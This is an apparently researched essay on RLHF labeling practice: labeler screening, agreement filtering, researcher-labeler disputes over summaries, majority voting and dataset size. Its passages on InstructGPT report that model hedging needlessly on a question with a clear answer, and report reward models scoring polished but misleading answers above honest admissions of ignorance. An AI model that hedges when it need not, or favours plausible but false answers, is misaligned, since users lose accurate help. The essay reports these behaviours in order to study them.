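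*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, also required candidates to match expert labels, but it sent all controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts to in-house labelers with extra training in ethics and safety. This seems more efficient than InstructGPT's testing of everyone for a skill that most prompts don't require, provided someone can identify the sensitive prompts beforehand.

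Pass rates on labeler screening tests vary widely. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), 167 of 787 candidates (21%) passed a test on 20 summarization samples that experts had already judged. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, 24 of 33 crowd workers (73%) passed a 10-item test, and all three labelers with PhD-level expertise passed theirs on the first attempt. Without an independent check on the labels produced after screening, a low pass rate could mean that a test was rigorous or confusing.

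The summarization project also kept checking labelers after they had passed. It repeated 5% of the samples to check each labeler's consistency and measured agreement between labelers after every 20 samples. If agreement fell below 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, labelers received a reminder to recalibrate. Like the shared questions in 2020, these checks could miss a shortcut that all the labelers used.

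### Credentials and filtering

Some projects rely more on qualifications and on filtering the labels afterward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 people. Labelers needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better.

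The labelers' agreement was extremely high for this kind of judgment, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. For each pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed best and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart.

Filtering like this can produce agreement even when the judgments are random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three judgments that agree best always gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker with six options and sometimes only three judgments, but the 0.89 still doesn't measure how well the labelers agreed before filtering. *Diverging Preferences* reports a kappa of only 0.39 for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, while Wang and colleagues list 0.878 for its filtered successor, HelpSteer2-Preference.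 The two figures may not describe the same judgments, but filtering probably explains much of the difference.

Training may also have given some of the dataset's labelers a shared bias. Labelers from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another vendor, Translated, more often called one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have taught its labelers, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. But the Translated labelers judged different prompts, which may have been easier for all the models, so training is only one possible explanation.

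Labelers' written reasons offer another check on how they decide. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify labelers' explanations of their choices. Factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, such as helpfulness and correctness, appeared in 90.1% of the explanations, and style in only 5.9%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had worked. The result shows that labelers knew which reasons they were supposed to give, but someone who chose the better-looking response could still have justified the choice by its content.

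### Are experts worth hiring?

AI developers evidently still see value in hiring people to label data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that major companies employ full-time teams to label preferences, though it proposes a cheaper alternative: collecting votes from ordinary users and filtering out the careless ones. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest language models to do the labeling.

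In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another. Crowd workers consistently agreed with the coders less, even though the researchers disabled copying and pasting and used several checks for bots and poor data. This weakens the case for hiring lightly screened crowd workers, at least for sorting texts into categories.

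*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German hate speech on TikTok, gives a more favorable picture of crowd workers. The researchers hired workers whose main qualification was proficiency in German, then had an expert relabel 120 items without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the majority of workers on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous.

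Unlike the InstructGPT paper, this study reports how well the workers agreed with someone outside their group. The average kappa was 0.65 between the expert and a worker but 0.47 between two workers. Random error would produce this pattern if the expert was much more consistent than the workers, which is plausible. With the 2019 summaries, by contrast, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers. For a task like this, a majority vote of ordinary workers may be a reasonable substitute for hiring experts.

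This depends on the expert's answers being a suitable standard, which is less certain for subjective judgments. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts rather than just remove it from the data as error. If experts weigh the same criteria differently, a hiring test based on one expert's labels could reject an equally qualified one.

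## When labelers and researchers disagree, who is right

OpenAI's researchers chose labelers who agreed with them, trained those labelers to agree more closely, and treated agreement as a sign of quality. This makes sense only if the researchers' own judgments are good. They had reason to wonder about that in 2020, when the trained labelers preferred lead-3, the first three sentences of a news article, to the reference summary. In 2019, the same preference had helped convince the researchers that something was wrong with their labelers.

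### The researchers check the labelers' work

On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the trained labelers scored lead-3 summaries an average of 0.69 points higher than the reference summaries on the 7-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues found that lead-3 kept a small advantage after they adjusted for length. To check whether the labelers were mistaken, the researchers examined 143 of their judgments. Labelers had scored lead-3 at least 3 points higher in 20 cases, and the reference higher by a similar margin in only 7.

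The researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 cases and found that they made sense. In 13 cases, the reference left out one of the article's key points, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article, so at least three references had both faults. The references come from the "highlights" that news sites print with their articles, which often assume that the reader has seen the headline. The dataset doesn't include headlines, so a point that appears only there is missing from the summary. Labelers see only the article, so facts from outside it look made up to them.

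For news, the researchers had told the labelers to care less about how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the references had started out as bullet points. Format alone therefore does not explain why the labelers marked the references down.

Stiennon and colleagues calculated that leaving out the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, most of the 0.69-point gap. But leaving out only the references' worst results inflates their score. If the sample was typical and the 7 opposite cases were equally lopsided, leaving out all 27 would still leave a gap of about 0.4 points. A few terrible references therefore don't explain the whole preference, though length may explain much of the rest.

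The review is weakened by the researchers knowing what the labelers had chosen and why, since a sensible explanation can persuade a reader who would have chosen differently alone. Scoring the summaries themselves before looking at the labelers' scores would have been a fairer check. The researchers also don't report examining the 7 cases that went the other way. However, persuasion is unlikely to account for the 10 cases where the reference contains a fact that the article doesn't, because anyone can verify that.

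Another result from the same evaluation can't be due to length. The researchers included T5, a Google model trained to imitate the CNN/Daily Mail references. T5's summaries were almost exactly as long as the references (316 characters against 314) but scored higher (5.92 against 5.54). They also copied much more from the article, with about 69% of their word pairs appearing there in the same order, compared with 37% for the references.

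### A partial vindication for the 2019 labelers

In 2019, OpenAI reported that its researchers found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message on both datasets. The researchers did not publish the readings behind this opinion, and their accuracy counts covered only summaries written by models. Most of the 2020 team had worked on the earlier project, so largely the same people had changed their minds about the news references by 2020.

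Their two opinions may conflict less than it seems. Someone who reads a few references will mostly see acceptable ones, while the 2020 review covered the one case in seven where the reference lost badly. Still, the 2019 labelers chose lead-3 over the news references 89% of the time, and later labelers with better instructions, hourly pay and months of feedback also preferred it.

This shows that many of the 2019 labelers' choices on news were defensible, but not that the labelers had good reasons for them. A labeler who noticed an invented fact in the reference would choose lead-3, and so would one who only looked for copied sentences. The 2019 labels came without explanations, so the researchers could not tell which reason a labeler had.

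### What other researchers found in the news references

Independent studies support the 2020 labelers. *SummEval* (2020), which had experts and crowd workers rate summaries, describes CNN/Daily Mail references that contained clickbait, pointed to other articles, or gave dates that the source article didn't support. Others were hard to follow because they were separate bullet points joined into a paragraph.

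In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, with three workers rating each summary. The workers judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the article supported everything in it, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Of 18 model setups, 15 scored higher than the dataset's reference summaries on coherence and 14 on relevance. The workers judged only 84% of the reference summaries faithful.

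The references did even worse on XSUM, a dataset that uses the opening lines of BBC articles as summaries. Only 37% were faithful. When the researchers showed an OpenAI model five of these references as examples, it learned to add unsupported information, and the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 97% to 77%.

Crowd workers' ratings may seem like weak evidence here, since the dispute began with doubts about paid labelers. The workers might just dislike paraphrase. To get better human summaries, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers from Upwork to summarize each article in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Mechanical Turk workers then rated a sample of these summaries by the same criteria.

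| Average over both datasets | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Reference summaries | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The freelance writers paraphrased heavily, and the workers rated their summaries far above the references. The references therefore scored low because they were poor summaries, not because the workers disliked human writing or paraphrase.

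Bad references also distort automatic scoring. On XSUM, ROUGE-L tended to rank models in the opposite order from the workers' faithfulness ratings. When Zhang and colleagues used the freelance writers' summaries as references instead, the relationship became clearly positive. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the original references with summaries written by large language models. These models can produce hundreds of summaries in hours, while a freelance writer needs about 15 minutes for each one.

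### Why Reddit is different

The Reddit evidence supports the researchers. In the 2020 project, labelers rated simple extractive summaries of Reddit posts poorly, and the reward models trained on their comparisons usually scored the reference summary above the lead-3 baseline.

News articles put the main facts first, while people on Reddit often take a while to get to the point. For example, in the first three sentences of the wedding dress post that had divided the 2020 labelers, the user is unsure whether the post is a request for advice or a rant, gives the date of the engagement, and remarks that the planning has been a struggle. The dress shopping, the absent mother and the bridal party all come later. A lead-3 summary, which copies those first three sentences, would be accurate but nearly useless to someone who had not read the post.

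The researchers also told labelers to care less about whether a summary served the same purpose as the original when judging news than when judging Reddit posts. Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, will often miss a question at the end of a post, so labelers had an additional reason to reject it on Reddit.

The researchers had trained the labelers to share their standard, so the labelers' verdict on Reddit is not independent evidence that the researchers were right. It would be even weaker evidence if the training had taught labelers to agree with the researchers on everything, but the news results suggest that it hadn't, since the labelers' conclusion there surprised the researchers.

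The 2019 labelers also saw worse references. The 2020 team removed Reddit summaries shorter than 24 tokens, after finding that those under 16 tokens were usually poor. It also removed summaries that contained too much profanity or began with words like "Edit" or "P.S." The 2019 labelers saw references that this filter would have removed, and it was reasonable to reject some of them. But comparing the two projects' lead-3 results suggests that filtering explains only a small part of the change. On Reddit, the 2019 labelers probably did prefer copies to many references that a careful reader would have chosen.

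### Do careful readers dislike copying?

In Stiennon and colleagues' pairs of Reddit summaries by the same model, the researchers chose the summary with more copied text at least as often as the labelers did. This suggests that a dislike of copying was not the main difference between their standards.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Who chose | Chose the one that copied more |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | Researchers | 62.3 ± 4.1% |
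| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | Individual labelers | 58.0 ± 1.2% |
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | Most common choice of three or more labelers | 62.7 ± 3.8% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion parameters | Individual labelers | 56.4 ± 0.6% |
| Trained with human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | Individual labelers | 52.7 ± 2.1% |

The last two rows suggest why careful readers might prefer the summary that copies more. The preference shrank as the model improved, until it was barely distinguishable from chance. A weak model often makes mistakes when it paraphrases, so the summary that stays closer to the post is more likely to be accurate. A better model makes fewer such mistakes, so copying is a weaker sign of accuracy. Another possibility is that the best policy's summaries all copied about the same amount, which would make copying a poor predictor of anyone's choice.

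Zhang and colleagues came close to comparing good paraphrases with good copies, which the 2019 project never did. They asked six people hired through Upwork to compare 100 pairs of news summaries without knowing who wrote them. One summary in each pair came from a freelance writer and the other from Instruct Davinci. The two sets of summaries had nearly the same average length, at 53 and 52 words, but very different styles. The passages that the model copied averaged 12.1 words, and the writers' averaged 2.1. When the researchers examined ten pairs more closely, they found that no writer had copied a whole sentence, although nobody had told the writers to paraphrase.

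Overall, the six people liked the copied summaries and good paraphrases of the same length equally. This makes it less likely that the lopsided 2019 results came from an ordinary taste for copied text. The comparison isn't perfect, because Instruct Davinci combined copied fragments rather than simply copying sentences, and these readers had no 30-minute deadline.

The split was even overall, but individuals differed widely. Their agreement on which summary was better had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07, where 0 is chance. The same people reached 0.32 when they judged which summary contained more facts, so carelessness does not obviously explain the low agreement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each person had a stable preference for one style or the other.

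One of the six researchers had also written summaries for the study, paraphrasing heavily, but chose the model's summaries, which copied more, 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, that is too close to 50% to prove much, but it raises the possibility that people judge summaries by a different standard than they use when writing them.

### When labelers pass on the researchers' mistakes

Closer agreement between labelers and researchers doesn't help when the researchers' instructions are flawed, because a labeler who follows a bad instruction carefully will pass the mistake on to the model more reliably than a careless labeler will.

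Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the density of the cannonball, and offered possible outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode. They suspect the model hedged on questions with fairly clear answers partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty.

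The individual labels could all have been reasonable. GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that the pumpkin would attract the cannonball because pumpkins are strong magnets, and anyone should prefer the hedged answer to that. But the label doesn't record whether the hedged answer won because it hedged or because it wasn't nonsense. If cautious answers often beat confident false ones, the reward model may learn to score caution highly everywhere. Researchers who checked these comparisons would agree with the labelers, so a high agreement rate would not reveal the problem.

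This explanation is only a suspicion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate a mistake. They did not count how often InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily or train a second reward model on labels collected without the instruction. They say the effects of different instructions need more study, and they expect that deliberately collecting examples of the problem would greatly reduce it.

A clearer conflict arose over harmful requests. The researchers wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about", but they had labelers put helpfulness first in the training data. The labelers who followed this instruction most closely were therefore training the model toward something other than the researchers' main goal. When the researchers asked the models for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The researchers had knowingly put helpfulness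 first because training a model to refuse some requests raised design questions that they left for later.

### Aligning a model to a small group

Even if the researchers communicated their standard perfectly, it would still be the standard of a few people at one company. Ouyang and colleagues raise this objection themselves and describe whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project the company chose those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

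"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022) claims to show only that its method can align a model with a particular group for a particular use, not that this group is the right one. The researchers doubt that any model could satisfy everyone at once, and suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also note that the average preference may be the wrong target. For example, the judgments of a minority's members might deserve more weight when the text mainly affects that minority. But most comparisons had only one label, so the researchers could hardly see where labelers disagreed.

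Reinforcement learning can make an average preference much more one-sided. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a direct answer to a personal question and 40% prefer a gentle one. A reward model that fits these labels will score the direct answer about 0.4 points higher, since $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. Ziegler and colleagues give the formula for the policy that would maximize the penalized reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

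Here $\rho$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty strength. With the 2020 value of $\beta = 0.05$, the direct answer's odds increase by a factor of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. If the starting model produced the two answers equally often, the optimal policy would produce the gentle one about once in 3,300 tries, although 40% of labelers preferred it. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it also shifts the model toward the direct answer.

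In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues defended their use of researcher labels on the grounds that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward. For tasks where people might disagree about what a model should do, they said researchers' labels were probably not an appropriate "gold standard". They wanted members of the groups affected by the model to help define good behavior and to work as labelers.

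Hagendorff and Fabi reject this exception for summaries. They argue that summarizing systems could greatly influence how people see the world, so affected groups should have a say in summaries too. Of the 21 labelers who answered the 2020 survey, 43% were in their twenties and none was 60 or older. Hagendorff and Fabi infer that the summaries probably neglect information of interest to older people. They cite older research on how people summarize, but did not check the summaries for this bias.

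Their argument is stronger for news than for most Reddit posts. A three-sentence summary of an article about a strike has to leave out some of what the workers or the employer said, and many readers may never see the full article. A bad summary of a Reddit question about dog fleas does less harm.

Hagendorff and Fabi propose that handpicked experts, such as language specialists, provide the baseline labels, which would become the standard only if the experts agreed with one another to a set level. This may catch oversights, but it doesn't settle who should choose the experts. It also rewards conformity, which is why Hagendorff and Fabi distrust the 95% agreement that the 2020 researchers reached after discussion.

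### What researchers are entitled to decide

Some disagreements can be settled by checking the article, regardless of anyone's authority. If an article doesn't contain a date, a labeler who says so is right even if every researcher missed it. The 2020 review was useful because the researchers were willing to check such points and change their minds.

The right length and style for a summary depend on its purpose, so researchers building a summarizer can decide that its summaries should be short and paraphrase the source text. A labeler who knows these rules and ignores them has made a mistake. But the researchers are responsible for telling labelers the rules, and the 2019 instructions never asked for paraphrase, so labelers who chose summaries copied from the source text were not breaking one.

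The researchers' authority does not extend to questions such as which jokes about a religion are acceptable or how a model should discuss abortion. The answers affect people outside the project, and skill at training language models does not give anyone a better claim to decide them. High researcher–labeler agreement on such questions shows only that the labelers have learned the researchers' opinions.

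*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes labelers who extend the designers' judgment, labelers who supply evidence, and labelers who have independent authority. Checking labels against the researchers' answers suits the first role best. Labelers who supply evidence are most valuable when the researchers are mistaken, and those with independent authority need not agree with the researchers. According to the paper, developers often explain their choices about labelers only partly or not at all.

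### Disagreement as information

Researchers increasingly study disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that several readings of a request can be valid and that pooling the labels hides all but one. Collecting opinions from a more diverse group does not solve this if the developer still trains the model toward a single preferred answer.

Experts don't necessarily share a single standard either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts' judgments of AI safety in mental health and traced their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms. If clinicians replaced the researchers, someone would therefore still have to decide which clinicians to follow. The paper also discusses DICES, another safety dataset, in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement, so a majority vote could consistently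 overrule the same groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question was asked, and some no preference at all. Preserving every disagreement would preserve a good deal of noise, so a developer needs to know whether the labelers have a preference before deciding whose should count.

OpenAI's later CoVal project asks people which values explain their choices between responses, such as caution or helpfulness, and empathy or directness. OpenAI reports that scores based on these values predict how people rank responses that were not used to develop the scores. Two labelers who choose different answers may agree about what each answer does well and differ only about which quality matters more, which a single label of the kind collected in 2019 can't show.

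OpenAI now also publishes its standard, in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the document. They mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. This gives outsiders a way to object that they lacked in 2019, when the standard was a few lines of instructions and the researchers' taste. But OpenAI still decides which objections to accept, and *our approach to the model spec* states that models should follow the applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result.

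## More labels or more careful labels

Trained labelers on hourly pay are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between many cheap labels and fewer careful ones. The right choice depends on what kind of errors the cheap labels contain. Collecting more labels can cancel out random errors, even if no one supervises the labelers, but it doesn't correct a bias the labelers share, and taking a majority vote can make that bias worse.

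### What a vote can repair

Suppose three labelers judge the same two summaries, and each picks the better one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3p^2(1-p)$. Adding these gives

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If each labeler is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

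Now suppose one summary is a copied passage that misses the point of the post, and the other is a paraphrase that captures it. If 60% of labelers pick any copied summary and the rest judge correctly, a single labeler chosen at random errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs 65% of the time, and a majority of nine errs 73% of the time.

| Chance that one labeler is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
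|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 65% | 72% | 83% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |

A reward model pools judgments in much the same way even if each item has only one label, because it learns from thousands of similar items that different people judged.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues eliminated random labeling error by replacing the labelers with a program. It always chose the story continuation that a sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, rated most positive. A small policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Evidently, a policy can learn a consistent standard almost completely from that many labels.

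But the classifier's standard differed slightly from what human readers meant by positive, happy text. In 77% of cases, labelers preferred a policy trained on only 5,000 human comparisons to one trained with the classifier.

### Three sizes of dataset in 2019

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues trained policies online with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. Labelers then compared summaries from pairs of policies, using 1,024 texts per pair.

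| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred 60,000 labels to 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| Preferred 60,000 labels to 15,000 | 79% | 47% |
| Average ROUGE score, 15,000 labels | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| Average ROUGE score, 30,000 labels | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Average ROUGE score, 60,000 labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |

Labelers did not consistently prefer summaries from policies trained on more labels. On Reddit posts, they preferred the policy trained on 30,000 labels to the one trained on 60,000. On news articles, the policy trained on the fewest labels did about as well as the one trained on the most. The paper reports significant gains from more labels on both datasets. The ROUGE scores for Reddit fit that claim, but on news the policy with the fewest labels scored highest.

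With 1,024 texts, the sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain a result as low as 40%. Chance variation between training runs is a better explanation. Ziegler and colleagues note that this variation was considerable and that repeating runs with human labelers was expensive.

A steady gain would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the evaluators were judging policies trained on their own pool's preferences.

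The label counts include repeats from the 5% of items that five labelers answered, so 60,000 labels would have covered only about 50,000 sets of summaries.

The label counts leave out quality-control questions and the work of labelers whose data Scale AI threw away. In a short run, this could easily be more work than producing the labels the researchers used. Some of the effort of finding good labelers is the same however many labels a project needs, so it is easier to justify for a large project or for several projects that share labelers.

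### More data from trained labelers

More labels had a clearer benefit in 2020, once the labelers were trained. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labelers' choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

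Increasing the data from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 doubled it three times and added roughly 3.3 points. Another 1.1 points would have required doubling the data again, with 64,000 more comparisons, and the first 64,000 had already taken thousands of hours of work.

The team usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible, even though repeated labels were more reliable. When three labelers judged the same comparison, their most common choice agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

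That improvement is close to what random error would predict. In the two-option version of the error model used earlier, labelers who agree with one another 72% of the time are each right about 83% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher who is right 83% of the time on about

$$0.92 \times 0.83 + 0.08 \times 0.17 \approx 78\%$$

of comparisons. If the labelers had instead agreed on all the clear comparisons and guessed on the rest, voting would not have helped at all, because a majority of guesses is still a guess. So a good part of the disagreement in 2020 probably consisted of individual slips. Even perfect labels would agree with such a researcher only 83% of the time, which means that three votes achieved almost half of the possible improvement.

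### Why throwing labels away did not help

Stiennon and colleagues also tried to improve the data by filtering it. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but removing them made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with other labelers or with the researchers did not help either.

This makes sense if the remaining errors were mostly random. Labels that are right 65% of the time still push the reward model in the right direction on average, so discarding them loses information.

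But these labelers had already been through the 2020 project's training and checks, so the result applies to the weakest labelers in a well-run team. It doesn't suggest keeping people who choose summaries by looking for copied sentences, since their mistakes would not cancel out.

### One label on three items, or three on one?

The 2020 figures can't show whether it is better to label three comparisons once each or one comparison three times. With a fixed budget, buying three labels per comparison would cut the number of comparisons to a third. That is about 1.6 halvings, and at 1.1 points per halving it would lower the reward model's accuracy by about 1.7 points. But the labels' agreement with researchers would rise by 5 points.

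The 5 points are for the labels themselves, while the 1.7 points are for a model trained on labels, which already averages out some of the random error in single labels. Voting would be worth the money if training on majority labels raised the reward model's accuracy by more than 1.7 points. Stiennon and colleagues do not report training a reward model on majority labels, so their results don't show whether it would.

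*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested this choice directly on other language tasks. With 12,000 labels in each case, it compared labeling 12,000 items once with labeling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority vote. The tasks were spotting offensive statements, judging how one sentence relates to another, classifying sentiment, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. Single labels gave better results on every task with all three models tested. The average scores for single labels and majority votes were 81.5 and 80.4 on offensive statements, and 58.7 and 56.9 on relations between sentences.

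A compromise did slightly better than single labels on these two tasks. Chen and colleagues labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and found the 1,000 items whose labels the model predicted worst. They used the remaining 2,000 labels on those items, then continued training on the corrected data. The average scores rose to 81.6 and 59.1. Checking labels that look wrong is a sensible use for repeated labels.

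The correct answers in these tests also often came from majority votes. A mistake shared by most labelers would have counted as correct, so the experiment compares only ways of dealing with random error.

### When single labels are enough

The answer also depends on how accurate the labelers are. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, derived an upper bound on how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best one available. For a fixed total number of labels, with $r$ labels on each item, the bound is proportional to

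$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta}$$

The $\sqrt{r}$ reflects the disadvantage of having fewer items. The quantity $\beta$ is the average weight that their algorithm gives to the wrong answer, and it falls as each item gets more labels. With one label per item and labelers of accuracy $p$, $\beta$ is $2p(1-p)$. The label is right with probability $p$, and the algorithm then gives the wrong answer a weight of $1-p$. The label is wrong with probability $1-p$, and that weight is then $p$.

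Putting numbers into the formula, for a very large dataset with two possible answers, gives these values, where lower is better:

| Labelers' accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 |

In theory, single labels are the best choice once accuracy reaches 82.5%. The 2020 labelers' accuracy, roughly estimated at 83%, is almost exactly at this threshold. This only weakly supports the team's decision to buy single labels, because the estimate is crude and the theory gives a bound on the error rather than its actual value.

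In experiments, labeling each example once worked best even with much less accurate labelers. This held in one test on images where only about a fifth of the simulated labelers were always right and the rest answered at random. Khetan and colleagues found the same with real people's labels of objects in photographs.

However, their result depends on the algorithm, which first trains a model on all the labels and compares each labeler's answers with the model's predictions. It then retrains the model, giving less weight to labelers who often disagree with it. A standard method estimates labelers' accuracy by comparing their answers with one another's, so it can't tell good labelers from bad ones when each item has only one label. With that method, collecting up to five labels per image improved the results.

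The algorithm would probably backfire if labelers shared a shortcut. If most of them picked copied summaries, the first model would learn to prefer copies. A careful labeler would then disagree with the model and lose influence, much as a careful freelancer could have failed Scale's benchmark in 2019. The theory excludes this case by assuming that a labeler's chance of making a mistake is the same for every item, but someone who looks for copied sentences makes mistakes on particular kinds of summaries.

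### High agreement can mean easy questions

If agreement between labelers is a sign of quality, training only on comparisons where everyone agrees might work best. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with the 2020 data. They took comparisons that more than one person had labeled and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range of agreement levels, and one sampled at random.

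The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 other comparisons. The high-agreement set also did well, but the low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate model. Gooding and Mansoor attribute this to how much the two summaries in a comparison differ in quality. In one comparison, all 22 votes went to the same summary because the other was garbled. In another, two reasonable summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each. A reward model trained only on lopsided comparisons learns to reject obviously bad summaries but sees few examples of a choice between decent ones.

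The four reward models also learned different things. The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The model trained on high-agreement comparisons had the highest rank correlation with ratings of factual consistency, at 0.75 compared with 0.35 for the balanced model. The balanced model's scores correlated more strongly with ratings of whether a summary selected the important content (0.74 compared with 0.51). So the choice of comparisons can change which qualities a policy learns, even if the labelers stay the same.

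The evidence is limited because each set was small, the random set closely resembled the balanced one, and the researchers judged the final policies only by ROUGE. But the findings fit the 2020 team's experience that low-confidence labels were worth keeping, since close choices are often the reason people are unsure.

A clearer question can also raise agreement, even if the comparisons are no easier. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving one overall preference. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on overall preference. Under the random-error model, these rates imply that a typical label is right 79% to 81% of the time on the separate questions and 74% on the combined one. A majority vote of three on the combined question would raise that to about 83%. Splitting the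 question therefore brought nearly the same improvement with two judgments per pair instead of three, though a shared bias could also have raised agreement.

### Anthropic's bet on the crowd

Anthropic relied less on training its labelers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Some picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

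The researchers spot-checked how well people wrote rather than selecting them by the quality of their labels, guessing that those who held interesting conversations would also be good judges. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much value for money as a smaller dataset with more checking. They collected about 162,000 comparisons, two and a half times as many as the 2020 summarization project.

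OpenAI later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the 2020 training data, although the two sets of comparisons may have differed in difficulty.

The reward models still learned well from these labels. Each doubling of the data raised their accuracy by roughly the same amount. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because training averages out much of the random error in the labels.

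However, only about 20 people in the crowd had produced roughly 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep working with. They also invited the chosen workers to a Slack channel, so the project had some of the close contact OpenAI had found useful.

Collecting more labels did not fix the mistakes that crowdworkers shared. Bai and colleagues did not expect them to check many facts, and found that they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. On a separate test written by researchers, the reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer gave the wrong number of electors needed to win a US presidential election. The researchers point out that these answers were unlike the model-written ones in the training data, which may be why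 the reward model misjudged them, but it also can't learn to score honest answers higher from labelers who don't check facts.

The researchers also split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. This is a good way to detect quirks that a reward model has picked up from limited data. It can't detect a preference for broken links, because that preference would be in both halves of the data.

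### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes from forum users instead of judgments from paid labelers. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the better one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

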